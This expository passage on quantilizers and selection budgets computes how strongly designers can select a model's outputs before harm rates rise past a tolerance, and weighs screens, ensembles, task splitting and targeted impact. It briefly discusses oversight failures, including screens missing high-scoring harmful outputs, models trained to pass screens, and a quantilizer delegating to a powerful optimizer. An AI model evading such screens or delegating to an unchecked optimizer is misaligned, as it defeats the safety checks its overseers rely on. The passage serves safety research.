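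More measurements help most for the less certain estimate, which here is the budget. Its margin of error is roughly 2.8/√k bits, where k is the number of harmful outputs found. With 50 million draws and about 50 harmful outputs, the margin would be 0.4 bits. If the best estimates stayed at 4.1 bits required and 3.3 available, and the two errors were independent, the combined margin would be about 0.7 bits. The designers could then conclude that the task needs 0.1 to 1.5 bits more than the budget allows, even though the separate intervals might still overlap.

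If none of N draws is harmful, the 3/N rule used earlier for failed attempts gives a budget of at least log₂(t·N/3) bits, with 95% confidence. Three million harmless draws support a budget of 3.3 bits, and each additional bit requires twice as many draws. Supporting a budget large enough for the +2 target would require about 5.2 million.

Designers who test many strengths of selection and choose the strongest one that appears safe are likely to choose one whose risk they have underestimated. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) address this by starting from a very low limit on the density ratio and raising it in steps. At each step, they estimate the risk by reweighting outputs from a safe model and adding an allowance for the next output being as bad as possible. They stop at the last limit before the estimate exceeds the tolerated risk.

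The allowance requires many outputs when harm must be rare. For a density cap of 10 and a tolerated harm rate of one in 100,000, it requires about a million safe outputs, even if none of them is harmful. The guarantee holds on average over repeated calibrations and assumes that future prompts resemble past ones. It includes a small extra term if the chosen limit is sensitive to single observations.

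In an experiment by Prinster and colleagues on designing sequences of symbols, more than 80% of the outputs broke the rules when the model had no such limit. A moderate limit slightly improved performance, apparently because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid sequences, but the tolerated failure rates were still above 60%. The experiment is therefore evidence that calibration works for common failures. Setting a budget for one-in-a-million harms would still require millions of draws or assumptions that designers cannot check by sampling.

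## What can designers do when the requirement exceeds the budget?

If a task needs 4.1 bits of selection and the budget is 3.3, designers have a gap of 0.8 bits to close. They can lower the requirement by starting from better outputs or scoring them more accurately, and they can raise the budget by making harmful outputs rarer before selection begins. Some of these changes improve one number but worsen the other, so designers need to recalculate both after every change.

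### Improving the base distribution

Suppose training or a better prompt raises the average output by 0.25 standard deviations and leaves the spread of scores unchanged. Selection then has to add only 1.75 standard deviations to reach an average of +2. Keeping the top tenth of outputs adds that much, so the requirement falls to 3.3 bits, which just fits the budget.

Training can improve a model by much more than this. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Ouyang and colleagues in which people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training. But training on human feedback is itself selection, so designers have to measure the trained model's harm rate before treating the model as a new base distribution.

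The new harm rate matters because a shift of 0.25 leaves no margin. If the rate doubles to two in a million, the budget falls to 2.3 bits and designers can keep the top fifth. Their best average is then 1.65, lower than the 1.75 that the original model could reach within its own budget. A shift of half a standard deviation is safer because it lowers the requirement to 2.6 bits, so the task still fits if the harm rate rises by up to two thirds.

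Training can also make outputs more alike, and selection gains less when outputs vary less. If the average rises by 0.25 but the standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.8, the remaining 1.75 equals 2.2 of the new standard deviations, and the task needs 4.8 bits. With that rise in the average, the requirement increases whenever the standard deviation shrinks by more than an eighth. Designers therefore need to measure the whole distribution of scores after training, because a higher average alone could mislead them.

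Prompting takes fewer resources than training, but Carey observed that a prompt can itself be a form of selection. A commenter under *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that if the training examples came with recorded rewards, developers could ask the model for an output with a reward in the top 5%. A model that had learned the examples exactly would then perform quantile selection with a cap of 4.3 bits, which exceeds a budget of 3.3 bits based on the examples' harm rate.

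A new base distribution can also make a dangerous action common. One worry about systems that aim for a merely good result is that they might build a maximizer to achieve it. MIRI replies that a quantilizer can avoid this if handing the job to a maximizer is very unlikely under its base distribution. Suppose designers retrain on recent human work in which one example in twenty hands the job to a powerful optimizer, and all of these examples score in the top tenth. A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth would then hand over the job half the time. The 3.3-bit limit would still hold, but it only limits the increase over the base rate, which is no longer small.

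### Training repeatedly on selected outputs

Developers can also improve the base distribution by training a model on its own best outputs, then repeating the process. Jermyn suggests that this gradual improvement might at least avoid a sudden switch to imitating a deceptive AI. But the bits from each round add up. If two rounds each keep the top 24%, together they keep the top 5.8% of the original outputs, so the harm rate could still be 17 in a million.

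Testing the model between rounds could help. The first round might have raised the harm rate to 4.1 in a million, but if harmful outputs score no higher than others, the rate will still be one in a million. The second round can raise the rate at most 4.1-fold, so designers need to show that the intermediate model's rate is no higher than 2.4 in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 1.2 million draws with no harmful output, or about 2 million with one. A model whose true rate is one in a million would pass the 1.2-million-draw test only 29% of the time, so designers should expect to need more draws.

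Developers who track only the KL divergence of each round can underestimate the total divergence from the base model. Suppose scores are normally distributed and each round tilts the distribution so that the average rises by half a standard deviation. Each round then has a KL divergence of 0.18 bits from the model before it, so four rounds appear to have used 0.72 bits. But the average has risen by 2 standard deviations, and the divergence from the base distribution is 2.9 bits, four times the apparent total. This happens because the gain grows with the square root of the divergence, so the square roots add up across rounds. Density caps are easier to track because the total in bits never exceeds the sum over the rounds.

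### Splitting the task

Suppose the task consists of four independent parts whose scores add up, each contributing a quarter of the variance. The standard deviation of each part is then 0.5. To raise the total by 2, selection has to raise each part by 0.5, which is one standard deviation. This requires keeping the top 38% of attempts at each part, or about 1.4 bits of selection per part.

Whether splitting the task brings it well within the budget of 3.3 bits depends on how many of the parts must combine to cause the harm. If only one of the four parts matters to the harm, only the selection of that part can make the harm more likely. If the harm needs several particular parts together, the factors by which selection can make each of them more likely multiply.

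| Parts that must combine to cause the harm | Largest increase in harm rate | Increase in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |
| 2 | 6.9-fold | 2.8 |
| 3 | 18-fold | 4.2 |
| 4 | 47-fold | 5.6 |

The designers tolerate a tenfold increase, so harms that involve one or two parts are within the budget, while harms that involve three or four exceed it. A single selection over the whole task raises any kind of harm at most 17-fold. Splitting the task is therefore worse than a single selection for harms that involve at least three parts.

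Four separate selections are stricter than one. A single selection over the whole task accepts an output with one weak part if the others make up for it. Separate selections reject that output and keep only about 2.1% of all combinations instead of 5.8%. MIRI mentions a related weakness in its announcement of Taylor's paper, which shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

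For example, a model might write a program in four modules. One reads customer records, another compresses files, a third selects where to store them, and a fourth sends data to outside addresses. None of the modules is unusual, but together they could publish the customer records. A reviewer who checks each module separately would have no reason to object.

Checks between parts must therefore cover the combination so far, and the last check must cover the finished whole. If every harm arises from all four parts together, the checks have to catch at least 79% of harmful combinations to reduce the factor from 47 to 10. If they also reject 20% of harmless combinations, they have to catch 83% of harmful ones, because replacing the rejected combinations makes those that pass more common. Each check must also be limited to accepting or rejecting, because a reviewer who picks the best of four finished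 programs adds up to 2 bits of selection.

Designers who know something about the sources of harm may need weaker checks. If at most 16% of base harm comes from combinations of all four parts, and the rest from single parts, the total increase stays below tenfold without any checks. Without that knowledge, designers have to divide the budget among the parts. Each part then gets 0.83 bits, enough to keep the top 56% of attempts, which raises the total to +1.4. Selecting once over the whole task would raise it to +1.75 on the same budget.

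These figures also depend on the parts being separable. If a report's quality depends mostly on how well its chapters fit together, choosing good chapters separately will not produce a good report. Blockwise best-of-n, which selects each passage of an answer in turn, has the same limitation.

### Screening out harmful outputs

A screen is a person or program that rejects outputs it recognizes as harmful before the designers select among the rest. If it catches half of all harmful outputs, the base harm rate falls from one in a million to one in two million, and the budget rises by one bit to 4.3, which is enough for the task. The screen would need to catch at least 42% of harmful outputs for the task to fit.

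Screening combines well with other remedies because each has to close only part of the gap between the requirement and the budget. Raising the average output by 0.12 standard deviations lowers the requirement to 3.7 bits, and a screen that catches only a quarter of harmful outputs raises the budget to 3.7 bits.

The extra bit is valid no matter how the missed outputs score, because the bound on harm already allows for all of them scoring highly. But the actual harm rate may not fall at all. Suppose that 28% of harmful outputs score in the top 5.8%, as in one of the earlier examples, so that selection multiplies harm by 4.9. A screen that misses half of the harmful outputs at every score level halves this to 2.4. If the screen instead misses all the high-scoring ones and catches enough of the others to still miss half overall, the multiple stays at 4.9. Designers who rely on the measured scores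 of harmful outputs instead of the worst-case bound therefore have to measure separately how often the screen misses high-scoring harmful outputs.

A screen's misses may be concentrated among high-scoring outputs when the same flaw affects the score and the screen. If a reward model and a screen were both trained on ratings by hurried readers, the reward model may give a confident false statement a high score and the screen may let it through. A second screen with the same weakness would add little. Two screens that each miss half of harmful outputs reduce the harm rate to a quarter only if their misses are independent.

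A screen's false alarms can also raise the requirement. If a screen rejects harmless outputs at random, the designers lose only some computation and a small part of the budget. But a screen that tends to reject unusual outputs might also reject the best ones. If it rejects the top-scoring 1%, reaching an average of +2 requires keeping the top 2.8% of the remaining outputs, which takes 5.1 bits. This raises the requirement by one bit, which cancels the benefit of halving the harm rate.

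Testing the screen requires naturally occurring harmful outputs, because the screen may recognize examples written by testers more easily. If it misses 5 out of 20 of these outputs, the earlier calculation puts its true miss rate below 46%, which supports an extra 1.1 bits of selection.

Developers should also keep the screen out of training. If they reward a model for passing it, the model becomes more likely to produce bad outputs that the screen misses, and earlier measurements of the screen's miss rate no longer apply.

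### Improving the proxy score

The 4.1-bit requirement assumes that the score measures true performance exactly. If the score is flawed, some of the selection favours its errors instead of true performance, which raises the requirement. Improving the score can lower the requirement towards 4.1 bits but never below, so it cannot bring the requirement within the budget in the running example. It can still raise the true performance that designers reach within their budget.

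Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of true performance and an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance. An *ensemble* averages the scores of several such models. Averaging partly cancels the errors that differ between models, but not the errors they share.

| Score | Correlation with true performance | Bits needed for +2 | Average true performance at 3.3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
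| One reward model | 0.71 | 7.4 | 1.24 |
| Average of four, half of the error variance shared | 0.78 | 6.2 | 1.38 |
| Average of four, errors independent | 0.89 | 4.9 | 1.57 |
| Perfect score | 1 | 4.1 | 1.75 |

If the models share half of their error variance, even an ensemble of unlimited size leaves the requirement at 5.8 bits. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors.

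More training data reduces errors as well, and Gao and colleagues found better curves with both more comparisons and larger proxies. But a lower average error is not always enough. Aminian and colleagues measure a proxy's error in a way that depends on the strength of selection β:

error = (1/β) · log of the average of e^(β · (true score − proxy score)²)

where the average is over the base distribution and both scores are ranks between 0 and 1. At very small β this is the ordinary mean squared error. As β grows, it approaches the square of the largest error anywhere. Suppose that a proxy is wrong by 0.8 on one output in 1,000 and almost exactly right on the others. Its mean squared error is 0.0006, which looks excellent. At β = 10, the formula gives 0.05, and at β = 20 it gives 0.30. New comparisons of typical answers might never include the outputs responsible, so designers should also collect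 ratings of outputs that strong selection has picked.

A pessimistic reward addresses the same problem by lowering the score of an output when the reward models disagree about it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several such rules from a single formula. They treat the reward of an output as uncertain, with a probability distribution instead of a single value. An imaginary adversary can replace this distribution with a worse one but has to pay β times the KL divergence between them. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

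pessimistic reward = −β · log of the average of e^(−reward/β)

This is exponential tilting again, applied to the possible rewards of one output and weighted towards the low ones. When β is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing and the formula gives the average reward. When β is close to zero, it gives the lowest reward that any member of the ensemble assigned. If the possible rewards are normally distributed, the formula becomes their average minus 1/(2β) times their variance.

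For example, suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and the other two give it −1, while all ten give a second answer 0.5. The first answer has the higher average, 0.6. At β = 1, its pessimistic reward is 0.18, so the second answer ranks higher. At β = 0.1, the first answer's reward falls to −0.84. The simpler formula for normal distributions gives −2.6 here, far below the lowest model score of −1. Hahami and colleagues warn of this exaggeration at small β.

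They nevertheless recommend the simpler formula for ensembles of the usual size, because a few models provide too little information to estimate anything more detailed. With five models, even the estimate of the variance has a typical error of 71% of the true value. The formula also works only if the models disagree more when they are more likely to be wrong. Standard training on comparisons weakens this link, because it gives the same label to a 51% preference and a 99% preference. Hahami and colleagues suggest training on the strength of each preference instead, but their paper contains no experiments.

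Experimental evidence is mixed. Hahami and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues (2024), who found that pessimistic ensembles reduced overoptimization. They also cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), who found that taking the lowest score could do worse than taking the average when the ensemble was too small or its members too similar. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, both training for the worst plausible reward and averaging several reward models did worse than PPO with a single model.

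Wang and colleagues' own method, which did best, minimizes the worst possible *regret*, which is how far a model falls short of the best model for the same reward. Suppose answer A has a proxy score of 1.0 and answer B has 0.8, and the scores may be wrong by a total of 0.5. A designer who maximizes the worst-case reward ignores A's higher score and chooses each answer half the time, because an adversary would always lower the score of the more common answer.

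Minimizing the worst-case regret gives a 70:30 split in favour of A. If B is really worth 1.3, this split averages 1.09 and falls short of the best choice by 0.21. If A is really worth 1.5, the shortfall is also 0.21. Any other split has a larger worst case. Wang and colleagues say this method is less overcautious than maximizing the worst-case reward because it still uses the proxy's ranking.

None of this enlarges the selection budget. As the allowed error grows, Wang and colleagues' ideal solution approaches giving every possible answer an equal chance, which is very different from the base distribution. A pessimistic reward might happen to give harmful outputs lower scores if they are unusual enough for the reward models to disagree about them. Designers would need a sample of harmful outputs to check whether it does.

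### Targeted impact

Taylor's paper on quantilizers proposes a further remedy, *targeted impact*. According to MIRI, designers would require the quantilizer to have a low impact only within a restricted domain that they specify. They might then get much of the benefit of strong optimization without proportional harm. For example, a system planning how to reduce a factory's energy use could change that use greatly, but its effects on emissions and workers' safety would have to stay ordinary.

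Jermyn doubts that the targeted-impact version differs from ordinary quantile selection. He observes that Taylor's sections on the two end with exactly the same condition, so both seem to lead to the same algorithm. He couldn't see where the improvement comes from, though he thought he was probably missing something. The replies to his post don't settle the question.

The idea can still be useful if designers keep the algorithm and change only how they measure divergence. They can group the factory plans by their side effects and compare how often each group appears before and after selection. If harm depends only on side effects, it can increase only as much as the harmful groups' share of the plans. Keeping the top 5.8% of plans is within the budget if no more than 58% of the plans in the harmful groups score that highly. Designers gain only if they can show that this condition holds. It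 is the same condition on harmful outputs as in the previous section, so Jermyn's doubt seems justified as far as the algorithm is concerned.

A different algorithm could enforce the restriction directly. The designers draw a plan from the base distribution, note its side effects, and then select among plans with the same side effects. Each kind of side effect remains exactly as common as before, so harms that depend only on side effects don't increase. However, this method requires more bits of selection. If differences between kinds of side effect account for a quarter of the variance in scores, selection can use only the remaining three quarters, and reaching +2 takes 5.2 bits within each kind.

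Both versions require a complete description of the side effects that matter. If the designers leave out noise, a plan that runs all the machines at night could become 17 times as likely under ordinary selection and about 37 times as likely under selection within each kind. Neither version limits harm from the intended effect. For example, a plan might save energy by switching off a cooling system that the factory needs.

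### Accepting less or declining the task

If no remedy closes the gap, designers can keep the top tenth and accept an average of +1.75 standard deviations. This loss is often small compared with the risk, since gaining the last quarter of a standard deviation would multiply the possible harm by another 1.7.

Designers can vary the amount of selection from one request to the next. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting it according to how well the system models what its users value, so that the system optimizes less in unfamiliar situations. The paper argues that designers could then get by with an imperfect score, or with one that covers a single task and leaves the value of everything else uncertain.

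The same approach works for harm rates. Suppose that eight of every nine requests are familiar, with a base harm rate of 0.5 in a million, and the ninth is unfamiliar, with a rate of 5 in a million. The overall rate is still one in a million, but the budget is 4.3 bits for familiar requests, enough to reach +2, and 1 bit for unfamiliar ones, enough for only +0.8. Designers could meet the full target on familiar requests and decline unfamiliar ones. They would have to recognize unfamiliar requests reliably and measure both harm rates, and the lower rate takes more draws to establish.

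Pass-or-fail tasks allow another kind of partial service. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts and the designers require 90%, they need 4.2 bits of selection. With a perfect checker, they could instead let the model make up to 13 attempts, return the first success, and return nothing if all 13 fail. This answers 49% of requests correctly and makes no output more than 9.7 times as likely. A fourteenth attempt would exceed the tenfold limit. About half of the users get no answer, but they know it and can ask a person instead.

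Large gaps leave much less room for compromise. Reaching an average of +4 takes 13.5 bits, about 10 more than the budget. To close that gap, training would have to raise the average output by 2.25 standard deviations without making harm more common, or a screen would have to miss at most one harmful output in about 1,200. Splitting the task into four parts would still require 4.1 bits per part, which is too much even for harms confined to a single part. With sixteen parts, each would need only 1.4 bits, but harms that arise from all sixteen together could become five million times as likely. Designers should decline such a task until they have a better base distribution, unless they have strong evidence about where harm comes from.
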